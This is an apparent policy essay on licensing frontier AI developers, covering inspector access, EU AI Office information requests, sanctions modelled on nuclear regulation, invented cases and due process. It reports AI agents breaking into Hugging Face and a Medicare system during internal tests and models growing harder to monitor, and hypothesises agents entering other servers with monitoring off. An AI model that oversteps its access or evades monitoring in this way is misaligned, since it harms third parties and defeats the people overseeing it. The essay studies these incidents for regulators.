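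The FRONTIER Act would do little to delay a developer that wanted to weaken its framework, because the developer would only have to publish a justification within 30 days after a material change. It could delete an approval requirement, release a model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later without breaching its duty to follow the framework. A licence could instead require 60 days' notice of any change that weakens the framework, and hold the company to the old version for models already in training. The company could still weaken its rules, but not to allow a release that was about to break them.

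The bill already contains the stronger remedy, which is for the regulator to set minimum framework contents that no company can remove. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write these regulations and would have to review them at least once a year. They would have to address every subject a framework must cover, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity, incident response and internal governance.

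Whether this works depends on how the official words the rule. A company could satisfy a rule that its framework must "describe how the developer decides whether to release a model" by writing "the chief executive decides." A rule that two named officers, one of them from outside the product team, must approve each release in writing would be specific enough to breach. Schuett and colleagues think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If so, the regulator might do better to approve each company's framework, make the approved version binding and review any proposed change. That would take more staff and give officials more discretion.

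Setting minimum contents for frameworks would also reduce an unfairness. If a company can lose its licence for breaking any promise in its framework, the company that promises most runs the greatest risk. A law could limit suspension and revocation to breaches of the required minimum. A company that broke a voluntary promise could still be held liable for misleading the public if it had kept advertising that promise.

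Anthropic's old pledge would have been hard to include in the minimum, because a duty to pause when safeguards are inadequate is a mixed ground. Some duties that would follow from the FRONTIER Act's list are also mixed, such as assessing whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. Dated files can show that the company did the assessment, but not whether it was right.

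The regulator can often avoid this by choosing its charge carefully. If a company released a model without assessing it, the regulator should charge it with skipping the assessment, which was wrong whatever the model could do, rather than with omitting safeguards that the assessment might have shown to be necessary. This does not help against a company that did every assessment, but did them badly.

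### What counts as refusal

All of these breaches leave evidence in the company's files, but the regulator can detect them only if it has access to those files. A licensing law would need to define refusal broadly enough to cover companies that withhold access without openly refusing it.

Open refusal is simple to prove, for example when an inspector asks for the release logs and the general counsel refuses to provide them. Large companies seldom refuse openly and are more likely to delay, by offering a meeting next month or by asking for a third clarification of a request that was already clear. The regulator can prove delay by keeping a dated record of its requests and the replies, provided that each request set a deadline. Some delay is reasonable. A company may need more than a weekend to produce two million log entries, and it should be able to say so and propose a date.

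Partial access is harder to detect, because inspectors may not know what is missing. A company might produce the final minutes of a safety meeting but not the draft that recorded an objection, or let inspectors interview staff only with a manager in the room. Inspectors can look for gaps by comparing sources. If an email refers to an attached test report that the company says does not exist, the company needs to explain the discrepancy.

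Destroying records is the most serious form of refusal because later cooperation cannot undo it. But computers often delete logs automatically, and a company that keeps them for only 30 days is not necessarily hiding anything. The law should therefore require the licensee to suspend routine deletion as soon as it receives a request or learns of an incident. After that, a deletion would be evidence of refusal unless the company could show that it had made a competent effort to prevent it.

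Companies may also misuse legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Privilege covers the advice but not the underlying facts. An engineer cannot make a security report secret by copying it to a lawyer, and a company must still disclose when an intrusion happened even if its lawyers discussed the date. The usual safeguard is a privilege log, which lists each withheld document with its date, author, recipients and the reason for withholding it. If the regulator doubts an entry, a judge or another neutral person can read the document. A failed privilege claim should count as refusal to cooperate only if it had no reasonable basis. Otherwise, companies would hand over advice the law entitles them to keep confidential.

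### Refusal and lawful objection

An inspector can also ask for something she has no right to see. A company that objects and asks a court to decide is using the legal system as intended. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court has applied it to business premises.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal workplace-safety inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho without a warrant or any complaint against it. The owner refused to let him past the customer area. The statute appeared to authorise the inspection, but the Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant if the owner objected. The warrant would have been easy to get, because the agency did not need evidence of a violation and could rely on a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to inspect.

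The Court had already made an exception to the warrant requirement for industries with a long history of close regulation, such as selling liquor or firearms. *New York v. Burger* (1987) extended it to a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars. Police asked the owner for his licence and vehicle records, and he had neither. They then searched the yard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for warrantless inspections of a closely regulated business. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating it, the inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit their time, place and scope clearly enough to substitute for a warrant.

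*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception. A city ordinance required hotels to keep details of their guests and show them to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the requirement to show the records because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. It also held that hotels were not a closely regulated industry, although they needed licences and had to follow many rules. The Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

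A government lawyer could argue that frontier AI should be the fifth closely regulated industry. The Court remarked in *Patel* that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare, and Congress would presumably license AI developers because it thought they did. But frontier AI has no history of close regulation, and the hotels in *Patel* kept their rights despite holding licences. If a drafter relied on the exception, a court could strike down the whole inspection power in the first case.

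It would be safer to build the review into the law. An inspector would make a written request, and the company would have, say, three working days to comply or ask a judge to narrow or cancel it. Refusal would mean doing neither, or disobeying the judge's order. Meanwhile, the company would have to preserve everything the request covered. In *Patel*, the Court said that an officer who reasonably suspects tampering may guard the records until the hearing. Companies could still abuse this procedure by challenging every request. A court could discourage this by making the company pay the costs of a baseless challenge, and a long run of baseless challenges might itself amount to delay.

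### Access for auditors

The FRONTIER Act gives officials no power to enter a developer's premises. It relies mainly on private auditors whom the developer hires. The annual auditor would be entitled to timely access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. The independent verification organizations that assess the largest developers would have a similar right.

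The developer could restrict access differently under the two rights. It could impose security rules on an annual auditor, including bans on taking notes, copying documents or removing them from the building. Its rules for a verification organization would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The organization's report would also have to describe any material limit on its access. This is useful because the regulator would learn that access was partial without anyone having to accuse the company of anything. The annual auditor's report would have to state the nature of the information reviewed, but the bill does not expressly require it to list what the company withheld.

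A law needs to say which limits on auditors are acceptable. A ban on note-taking, for example, may protect a secret worth billions to a rival, but it also makes it hard for an auditor to compare 300 approval records with 300 release dates. Under the bill, a developer could impose that ban on its annual auditor and still claim to have cooperated fully.

The bill is also unclear about whether the government would see the unredacted annual audit. One provision gives officials access to a redacted version on request. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. A company that sent only the redacted report could cite the first provision, so a tribunal might not find that it had refused anything. The bill clearly gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General unredacted verification reports and supporting materials on request. A developer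 that denied a verification organization access could face daily fines and a court order, but the bill does not make denial grounds for stopping the developer from operating.

### The European Union's information requests

The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, request documents and information directly from providers of general-purpose models, as the Commission's *Article 91* page sets out. The Office's enforcement powers over these providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

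If the answers are not good enough, the Commission can evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts and request access through an API (an interface that lets outside software use the model) or by other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules also covered model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them.

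Under European law, a poor answer thus leads to a model evaluation. If refusal were a ground for suspending or revoking a licence, the regulator could also take either step when a developer denied the experts access, without knowing what the evaluation would have found.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

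Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information." The word "simple" may have legal consequences. Mondaq reports that for some AI systems under the Act, nobody has to answer a simple request, but a company that does can be fined for a misleading reply. It describes requests to providers of general-purpose models as binding and lists fines for ignoring one. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Commission distinguishes simple requests from requests by formal decision. A licensing law should require every request to state whether the company must answer, because a company that ignores a voluntary request has not refused to cooperate.

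No developer seems to have refused to cooperate so far. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had answered, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies further questions about their agents' break-ins. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

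Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a complete picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, so the gaps may not mean that companies gave only partial access. To prove partial access, as with concealment, the regulator would need a document showing that the company had the missing information when it replied.

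There is also a plausible legal objection to these requests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Both positions are arguable. If OpenAI declined to answer on this basis and asked a court to rule, a regulator should treat that as a lawful objection, and as a refusal to cooperate only if OpenAI lost and still did not answer.

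The AI Office may struggle to tell a full answer from a partial one. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. According to an Agence Europe headline, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Those 40 have to read the replies of every major developer.

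### Laws that exclude companies for refusing

Two American laws make refusing to cooperate with inspectors sufficient grounds for exclusion from a market. Since 2012, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has treated a drug as adulterated if the owner or operator of the factory that made it "delays, denies, or limits an inspection" or refuses to allow one. Companies may not sell adulterated drugs in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to prove only that the owner or operator obstructed or refused the inspection. It does not have to test the drug, and the ban applies even if the drug has no defect.

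Because the statute covers delay and limits as well as open refusal, the FDA has published guidance on what these terms mean. Its examples include a factory that leaves inspectors in a conference room, without the documents or people they need, for so long that it interferes with the inspection, and a factory that rejects a proposed date without a reasonable explanation. Companies sometimes have good reasons for their actions, so under the guidance a manager who asks an inspector to put on protective clothing before entering a sterile room has not limited the inspection.

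An AI law could copy this by treating a model as unlicensed while its developer refuses to let inspectors see the records of how it was trained and tested. The sanction would then apply to the model the regulator could not check, not the whole company. The comparison is weaker for requests that concern the whole company, such as one for its whistleblower files, because there is no single product to exclude.

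The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 penalises companies for someone else's refusal to allow inspections. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, but for more than a decade China had kept it from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Under the Act, if a foreign authority's position prevented the Board from inspecting a company's auditor for three years in a row, the Securities and Exchange Commission had to ban trading in that company's shares, whether or not anyone had shown that its accounts were false.

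The Board determined in December 2021 that it could not inspect auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. During 2022 the Commission named more than 100 companies whose shares could have been banned from trading in early 2024. In August 2022 five large Chinese state-owned companies announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks later the Board signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong, where they spent nine weeks examining audits by two firms. On 15 December the Board announced that it had obtained complete access, and it withdrew its determination. Later that month Congress cut the three years to two.

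The deadline probably contributed to this outcome, since years of negotiation without one had failed. The case does not prove that such threats always work, because China had its own reasons to keep its companies' access to American investors, and Congress was already considering the shorter deadline during the negotiations. The Act also put pressure on companies that could not open the files themselves, because that was their government's decision. An AI developer would usually control its own records, which makes exclusion fairer, but it might face the same problem if a foreign law stopped it from sending logs abroad. A licence could give such a developer time to move the records or the work somewhere inspectors could reach.

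The inspections also uncovered problems that the lack of access had concealed. In May 2023, the Board reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits its staff had examined.

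## Choosing between a warning, a fine, suspension and revocation

A regulator that has proved one of these breaches still has to choose a sanction that fits its seriousness. A developer that filed an incident report two days late and one that hid a theft for a year have both broken a reporting duty, but revoking the first developer's licence would be far too harsh.

### Graduated enforcement

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a common way of making this choice in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They arranged the regulator's options in a pyramid, from persuasion at the base, where most cases end, through warning letters, fines, criminal penalties and suspension, to revocation at the top. The regulator normally starts low, moves up if the company does not cooperate, and comes back down when it does.

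Milder sanctions, such as warnings, work because the regulator can escalate to harsher ones. Suppose an inspector asks a developer to close 20 unused accounts that can reach its model weights, which would cost $50,000. If the inspector can only repeat the request, the company may never do it. If ignoring the request leads to a $1 million fine and then a halt to training, a manager who believes the threat will probably close the accounts that week.

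A regulator also needs sanctions between a warning and revocation. If it could only send letters or revoke licences, it would answer nearly every breach with a letter, and companies would soon notice. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, has a similar gap. For misconduct, it provides fines and injunctions (court orders to comply), but it provides no way to suspend a registered developer for lying, because its emergency orders can be issued only on grounds of a model's capabilities.

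Starting with a warning suits breaches that do limited harm the first time. It works less well for AI when a single breach, such as switching off the monitoring in a hacking test, could be disastrous. A cynical company could also treat the first warning about each duty as permission to break that duty once. The law should therefore let the regulator start with any sanction and give reasons for its choice.

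### What moves a case up or down

The regulator should usually consider six factors when choosing a sanction: how serious the breach was, whether the company intended it, whether the company had done it before, whether the company reported it, whether the company has fixed the fault, and whether the regulator can still trust what the company says.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a written policy for weighing such factors since 1980. The latest revision took effect on 27 February 2026, and the changes the NRC (2026) lists concern examples and details rather than the basic structure. Officials assign a violation a severity level after considering its actual and potential consequences, whether it hindered the NRC's oversight, and whether it was wilful.

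| Level | Consequences that the violation had or could have had | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| I | Serious, for example because a safety system failed when the plant needed it | Monitoring failed while an agent was breaking into a hospital |
| II | Significant, for example because a safety system could not have worked for an extended period | Monitoring was off for three months, but nothing happened |
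| III | Moderate, for example because a safety system could not have worked for a short period | Monitoring was off for two days |
| IV | Slight, but more than minor | Staff tested the monitoring a month late |
| Minor | Less than level IV | Staff tested it on time but dated the form wrongly |

The NRC takes no formal action over minor violations, although the company must correct them. It normally issues no formal citation for a level IV violation if the company fixes it, did not commit it wilfully and had not previously failed to fix the same problem. For more serious violations, levels III to I, the NRC considers fines and can also issue orders that modify, suspend or revoke a licence.

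A violation's level can be raised if it was wilful, which under the policy includes careless disregard of the rules as well as deliberate violations. Officials also consider the rank of the person responsible and what the company gained. A minor violation is no longer treated as minor if the company refuses to correct it within a reasonable time.

The NRC bases the severity of a failure to report largely on the seriousness of what the company should have reported, and it may assign a lower severity level to a late report than to no report at all. It does not normally cite a company for failing to report an event that the company did not know about. But it can cite a company that knew the facts and did not realise it had to report them. An AI regulator could likewise cite a developer whose engineers knew of a break-in but whose lawyers had misread the reporting rules.

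The NRC uses a separate process to measure the risk of most violations at operating nuclear power stations. It reserves its severity levels for violations that had actual consequences, may have hindered its oversight, or were wilful. It therefore does not rely on risk measurements alone when a company misleads inspectors.

An AI regulator could copy the NRC's factors for oversight and wilfulness almost unchanged, because neither needs a model evaluation. The factor for potential consequences is harder to copy, because scoring each theft of weights by the harm it could cause would make the sanction depend on evidence of the model's capabilities. A law could prevent this by fixing a severity level for each type of event in advance. For example, it could place every theft of a frontier model's weights at level I, although this would rate some thefts of fairly harmless models too severely.

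### Credit for finding and fixing a fault

When the NRC considers a fine, it usually asks whether the company deserves credit for finding the problem and whether it fixed the problem promptly and thoroughly. The answers lead to one of three outcomes, unless officials use their discretion to decide otherwise.

| | Good repair | Poor repair |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for finding the problem | No fine | Standard fine |
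| No credit | Standard fine | Double the standard fine |

If a company's level III violation is its first in about two years and was not wilful, the penalty depends only on how the company corrects the problem, and is normally no worse than the standard fine.

A company normally gets credit if it finds a fault before it causes an accident, even if it missed earlier chances. After an accident, officials consider how easy the fault was to discover and whether the company was looking for it. By that standard, OpenAI could fairly claim some credit for finding the Medicare break-in by searching its own archive. Its claim would be weaker for the Hugging Face intrusion, which the victim announced first and which followed warnings to OpenAI's staff in May and June.

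*NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), by Morgan Lewis, a law firm with nuclear clients, describes notices of violation and fines as the NRC's main tools. The firm counts 71 "escalated" actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, a category that covers violations at level III and above. The NRC's reliance on notices and fines fits Ayres and Braithwaite's account, but it does not show that the threat of revocation keeps the number of serious cases down, because an industry that was careful for other reasons would produce similar figures.

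### The available sanctions

A regulator that can choose among several sanctions can aim at the part of the company that failed.

| Sanction | When it is useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The company saved money by breaking a rule that it can now follow | A rich company may treat it as a cost of doing business |
| Conditions on the licence | A particular fault has a known repair | Inspectors must check the repair |
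| Imposed monitor (an outside expert who works inside the company and reports to the regulator) | The regulator doubts the company's reports | The company may hide things from the monitor too |
| Removal of managers | Particular people lied or ignored warnings | Their successors may face the same pressures |
| Ban on new training runs | The company cannot protect its next model | Existing models stay in use |
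| Stop to releases | The company skips its release checks | Staff can still use new models internally |
| Stop to internal use | The company cannot control its own agents | Outsiders find it hard to verify, and it may halt safety research |
| Full suspension | The fault affects all of the company's work, or it refuses inspection | Customers lose products that had nothing to do with the breach |
| Short renewal, such as six months instead of five years | Repairs look good but need time to prove themselves | Officials may start renewing out of habit |
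| Revocation | No condition would let the regulator rely on the company | The company keeps its knowledge and perhaps its weights |

Some of these sanctions already exist in nuclear regulation or in the FRONTIER Act. Morgan Lewis notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can bar individuals from the nuclear industry for a fixed period or permanently. Such a ban stops managers who would otherwise move to a competitor.

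The closest thing to a monitor in the FRONTIER Act is an extra assessment. The Under Secretary of Commerce could require one from the largest developers at any time, for instance to check repairs or after a serious incident, but the developer would still hire the auditor. A regulator that no longer trusted a company would want to choose the monitor itself and make the company pay for it.

The bill's emergency orders could also be limited to certain users, uses or means of access, and could apply only while a particular safeguard was missing. A regulator acting on conduct grounds could similarly forbid a developer to give its agents internet access until its monitoring worked, without restricting its chatbot. Unless an emergency order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's outputs. Any partial suspension needs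 a rule like this, or the company could keep running a slightly altered copy.

A ban on training is harder to enforce than a ban on releases, because nobody outside the company sees a training run. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose AI chips that could block very large computations unless they have a current licence. The regulator could enforce a ban or a short renewal by letting that licence lapse. The proposal still needs substantial research, and they expect that early versions might have to be less secure. Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to rely on computing records and electricity use.

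Stopping a company's work can also cause harm. NRC staff must consult the commissioners before any action that requires weighing the dangers of a shutdown against those of continued operation. An AI regulator would face the same problem if hospitals used a developer's model to detect intruders in their networks. This is a reason to prefer a partial suspension whenever one would deal with the fault.

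### How large the fines are

A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day. The table compares that revenue with the largest fines under the FRONTIER Act, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. For providers of general-purpose models, the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher.

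| Penalty | Largest amount | Share of annual revenue | Time the company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, false registration for a year ($10,000 a day) | $3.65 million | 0.02% | 1.6 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, one reporting breach for a year ($1 million a day) | $365 million | 1.8% | 6.7 days |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |
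| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for a year ($10 million a day) | $3.65 billion | 18% | 67 days |

The $20 billion is an assumption, and the true figure for any one developer may be very different. Private companies need not publish full accounts, and press reports often rely on unnamed sources. Many reports also give "annualised" revenue, which multiplies a recent month's sales by twelve and can greatly overstate what a fast-growing company earned in the past year.

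An error in the revenue estimate matters more for some fines than for others. If the developer's revenue were $60 billion, a year of $1 million daily fines, or $365 million, would fall to 0.6% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would rise to $1.8 billion and remain 3%. A fixed fine therefore becomes a weaker penalty as the company grows, unless legislators keep raising it. Revenue can also be a poor guide to what a developer can pay, because one that spends more than it earns may struggle to find $365 million that a profitable company could pay easily.

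The fine for a false registration is too small to deter anyone it covers. A company that barely qualifies as a large developer under the bill spends an average of $333 million a year on AI, so a full year of these fines would add about 1% to its AI spending. Officials might instead seek the bill's general penalty of $1 million a day, which applies to violations of the same section, but the company would argue that Congress set a specific penalty for registration and meant that one to apply.

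Raising the fines would help, but a fine large enough to deter a major developer might bankrupt a smaller one or leave it without money for repairs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says it does not intend fines to put a licensee out of business or affect its ability to work safely, and that it uses orders to suspend or end the work. Its fines are small. PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026) puts the maximum at $372,240 per violation per day. In the United States, a regulator may also have to give a company a jury trial before it can collect a large fine.

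### Three invented cases

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have each broken the terms of their licences.

A thief used a former contractor's account to copy the weights of Alder's newest model. Alder's security team noticed on Tuesday, reported the theft on Wednesday and closed the account. The company has not finished replacing the system that left old accounts open.

One of Birch's agents entered another company's test server and read a worthless file. A director told staff to leave this out of their report, then told an inspector that there had been no incidents. An employee revealed the truth four months later. Birch has corrected the report, but the director is still in his post.

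Three times in 14 months, Cedar has refused to give inspectors its release logs, each time after a judge had upheld the request. Nobody outside Cedar knows what the logs contain.

The regulator scores each company from 0 (no concern) to 3 (grave concern) on the six factors.

| Factor | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Intent | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Repetition | 0 | 0 | 3 |
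| Failure to report | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Failure to repair | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Loss of trust | 0 | 3 | 3 |

It then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the weighted scores. The weights always sum to 12, so the highest possible total is 36. A total of 9 or less indicates a warning, 10 to 18 a fine or conditions, 19 to 27 a suspension, and 28 or more revocation.

| Weights | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
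|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for every factor | 10: fine or conditions | 22: suspension | 30: revocation |
| 7 for seriousness, 1 for the rest | 23: suspension | 17: fine or conditions | 27: suspension |
| 7 for trust, 1 for the rest | 5: warning | 29: revocation | 33: revocation |

The facts are the same in every row, but each company's sanction changes at least once. A regulator that cares most about harm treats Alder more severely than Birch, while one that cares most about honesty gives Alder a warning and revokes Birch's licence over a worthless file. No formula can determine which regulator is right. The regulator should publish its weights before it has a case to decide, because officials who chose them after seeing the file could reach almost any result they wanted.

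The scores are also open to argument. Cedar's 2 for seriousness is a guess, because its refusal prevents anyone from checking. If the logs turned out to be harmless and the score fell to 0, Cedar's result with equal weights would drop from 30 to 26, which points to suspension. But lowering the score because evidence is missing would reward Cedar for withholding that evidence.

Birch complains instead that the grid counts one lie three times, under intent, failure to report and loss of trust. If the lie counted only under intent, Birch's score with equal weights would fall from 22 to 10, the same as Alder's. In its policy, the NRC warns officials against similar double counting, in which a missed chance to find a fault is both a violation and a reason to refuse credit. The regulator could reply that intent concerns what the director did, while trust concerns whether it can believe Birch next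 month. But the same evidence answers both questions, so loss of trust should add to the score only if there is a reason to expect more lies, such as Birch leaving the director in his post.

A grid is still useful as a check. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009*, Crowell (2025), an NRC commissioner, accepted that enforcement involves staff judgement but thought similar violations should ideally have consistent outcomes. A regulator that departed from its published grid would have to explain why, and the next company could compare its treatment with that explanation.

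With equal weights, Alder should get a deadline for replacing its account system and no fine if it meets the deadline. Birch should have to remove the director and stop releasing models until an outsider has rechecked its past incident reports. The grid points to revocation for Cedar, but a suspension that ends when Cedar hands over the logs might get the regulator what it needs. The British Gambling Commission's *Licensing, Compliance and Enforcement Policy* likewise allows the Commission to suspend a licence during a review if the company fails to cooperate.

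### When to revoke instead of suspending

Suspension makes sense only if the company could do something to end it. Before revoking a licence, the regulator should therefore ask whether any condition would let it rely on the company again. Similarly, under its policy, the NRC reserves the label "material false statement" for egregious cases, and may modify, suspend or revoke a licence by order when a serious failure to correct or provide information raises questions about a company's "fundamental trustworthiness."

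Such conditions exist for Birch. Replacing its director would remove the person who lied, and sending copies of its security logs straight to the regulator would mean inspectors no longer had to take the company's word for what its agents had done. Cedar can end its suspension by handing over the logs. If it still refuses after 60 days, or has destroyed them, the case for revocation becomes much stronger.

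A company's lawyers can always suggest another condition, so the regulator should consider only those that its staff can check, that the company can meet by a fixed date, and that do not depend on the honesty of anyone who has lied before. A company that has already broken a similar condition should have to explain why it would comply with the new one.

Even with those limits, new managers and a strict monitor may make most large companies reliable enough that the regulator never has to revoke their licences, because the people who lied are employees whom the board can replace. This is less likely to work when the deceit came from the owner. If a controlling shareholder ordered the false reports and will choose the next directors, he can replace the managers with others who will obey him and tell them what to keep from the monitor. The regulator could order him to sell his shares, but if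 he refuses or sells them to an ally, it should revoke the licence.

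## Notice, evidence, hearing and appeal

The scores for Alder, Birch and Cedar are based on the assumption that the regulator's facts are correct. Before the regulator acts on a score, the company needs a chance to show that the facts are wrong or that they do not justify the sanction.

### The ordinary procedure

Suppose the regulator wants to suspend Birch's licence because a director told an inspector that there had been no incidents. The ordinary procedure has seven steps. The times in the table are invented.

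| Step | What happens in Birch's case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Inspectors collect the agent's logs and the director's messages, and interview the employee who revealed the incident | 60 days |
| Written notice | The regulator tells Birch which answer was false, which ground applies and what sanction it proposes | 1 day |
| Access to the file | Birch receives the evidence, including anything that helps its defence | 7 days |
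| Chance to correct | Birch replies, and can show that it complies or put the fault right | 30 days |
| Hearing | An official who took no part in the investigation hears the director and the employee | 20 days |
| Decision with reasons | The official sets out what Birch did and why it deserves the sanction | 14 days |
| Appeal | A court checks the decision | 6 to 12 months |

On this timetable, the decision comes 72 days after the notice process begins and 132 days after the investigation does.

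The notice has to be specific. If it accused Birch only of dishonesty, Birch would not know which of several hundred answers to defend. Birch also needs access to the file, where it may find something that the regulator overlooked. For example, the inspector's notes might show that she asked only about incidents involving customers, in which case the director's answer was true.

The appeal court needs the written reasons. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts have normally judged an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. A regulator that suspended Birch for lying could not defend the suspension a year later by arguing that Birch also had poor security.

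### Why a licence is property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take a person's property without "due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Both protect companies as well as people.

In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a driving licence. Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers who had been in an accident unless they deposited enough money to cover the damages claimed. Bell was a clergyman who drove between rural communities, and a girl had ridden her bicycle into his car. Georgia gave him a hearing but refused to consider whether he was to blame. The Court ruled that the state could not take away a licence without due process, because a licence may become essential to a person's livelihood. The hearing had to cover whether Bell was likely to be liable for the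 accident.

An AI law could repeat Georgia's mistake by allowing suspension for negligent security but limiting the hearing to whether a theft had happened. The company could not then contest whether its security had been negligent.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a harness-racing trainer whom New York suspended for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court treated his licence as property because state law let him keep it unless the authorities could show he was at fault. A licensing law that lists the grounds for revocation therefore gives developers a property right in their licences, and so a claim to a hearing. That claim would be much weaker if the law let an official withdraw a licence at any time for any reason.

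### How much procedure a developer is owed

American courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how far added safeguards would reduce it, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government and the public. In that case, the Supreme Court let officials stop a man's disability benefits before an oral hearing. It reasoned that such decisions usually rested on doctors' reports, and that he could answer in writing and have a full hearing later.

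A frontier developer with revenue of $20 billion a year would lose about $4 billion in sales if the regulator wrongly suspended its whole licence for 72 days. The American government usually does not have to compensate a company for such losses. The developer's customers would also lose a service.

The risk of a mistake depends on the ground. An exchange of letters will probably expose any error in a charge that a report arrived two days late. But if the charge is that a director knew his answer was false, the decision may depend on whether he or the employee is telling the truth. That is hard to settle in writing, so Birch should be able to question the witnesses.

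A hearing before suspension costs the government money and may prolong a danger. If a hearing cost $5 million and lowered the chance of a wrongful suspension from 10% to 4%, it would save the company $240 million on average (6% of $4 billion). Courts do not make this calculation, but it shows that expense is a poor reason to deny a hearing to a company of this size. The danger during the wait can be a good reason. A company that filed some reports late last year is no more dangerous during the 72 days, but one whose agents still have unmonitored internet access may be. An emergency suspension, which takes effect before a full hearing, is meant for the second kind of company.

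### A chance to comply first

Section 558(c) of Title 5 of the US Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act, requires a federal agency to notify a licensee in writing before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke its licence. The notice must state the facts or conduct that might justify this. The agency must also give the licensee a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. It can skip these steps if the breach was wilful, or if "public health, interest, or safety" requires it.

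The exceptions remove only this preliminary warning and second chance. The company still gets whatever hearing the Constitution and the licensing law require.

| Conduct | Does the company get a second chance? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Staff file an incident report two days late by mistake | Yes | The breach was careless and poses no continuing danger |
| The company forgets to commission its yearly audit | Yes | It can still commission one |
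| A director knowingly gives an inspector a false answer | No | The breach was wilful |
| Managers decide to hide a theft of model weights | No | The breach was wilful |
| The company defies a judge's order to hand over logs | No | The breach was wilful |
| Managers ignore an urgent report of a security flaw for eight months | Unclear | Courts disagree about whether carelessness can be wilful |
| Thieves are using a flaw that the company missed and cannot yet close | Probably not | The breach was not wilful, but safety may require faster action |

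Some federal appeals courts count careless disregard of a legal duty as wilful, while others require an intentional breach or gross neglect of a known duty. The conduct of the managers who ignored the report would probably be wilful under the first test, but under the second the regulator might have to show that they knew the law required them to act. A licensing law could avoid this dispute by defining "wilful".

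Where both exceptions might apply, the regulator should usually rely on wilfulness, because relying on safety could reopen the dispute over how dangerous the model is. The word "interest" is also broad enough to excuse almost anything, so relying on it routinely would make the rule mostly ineffective.

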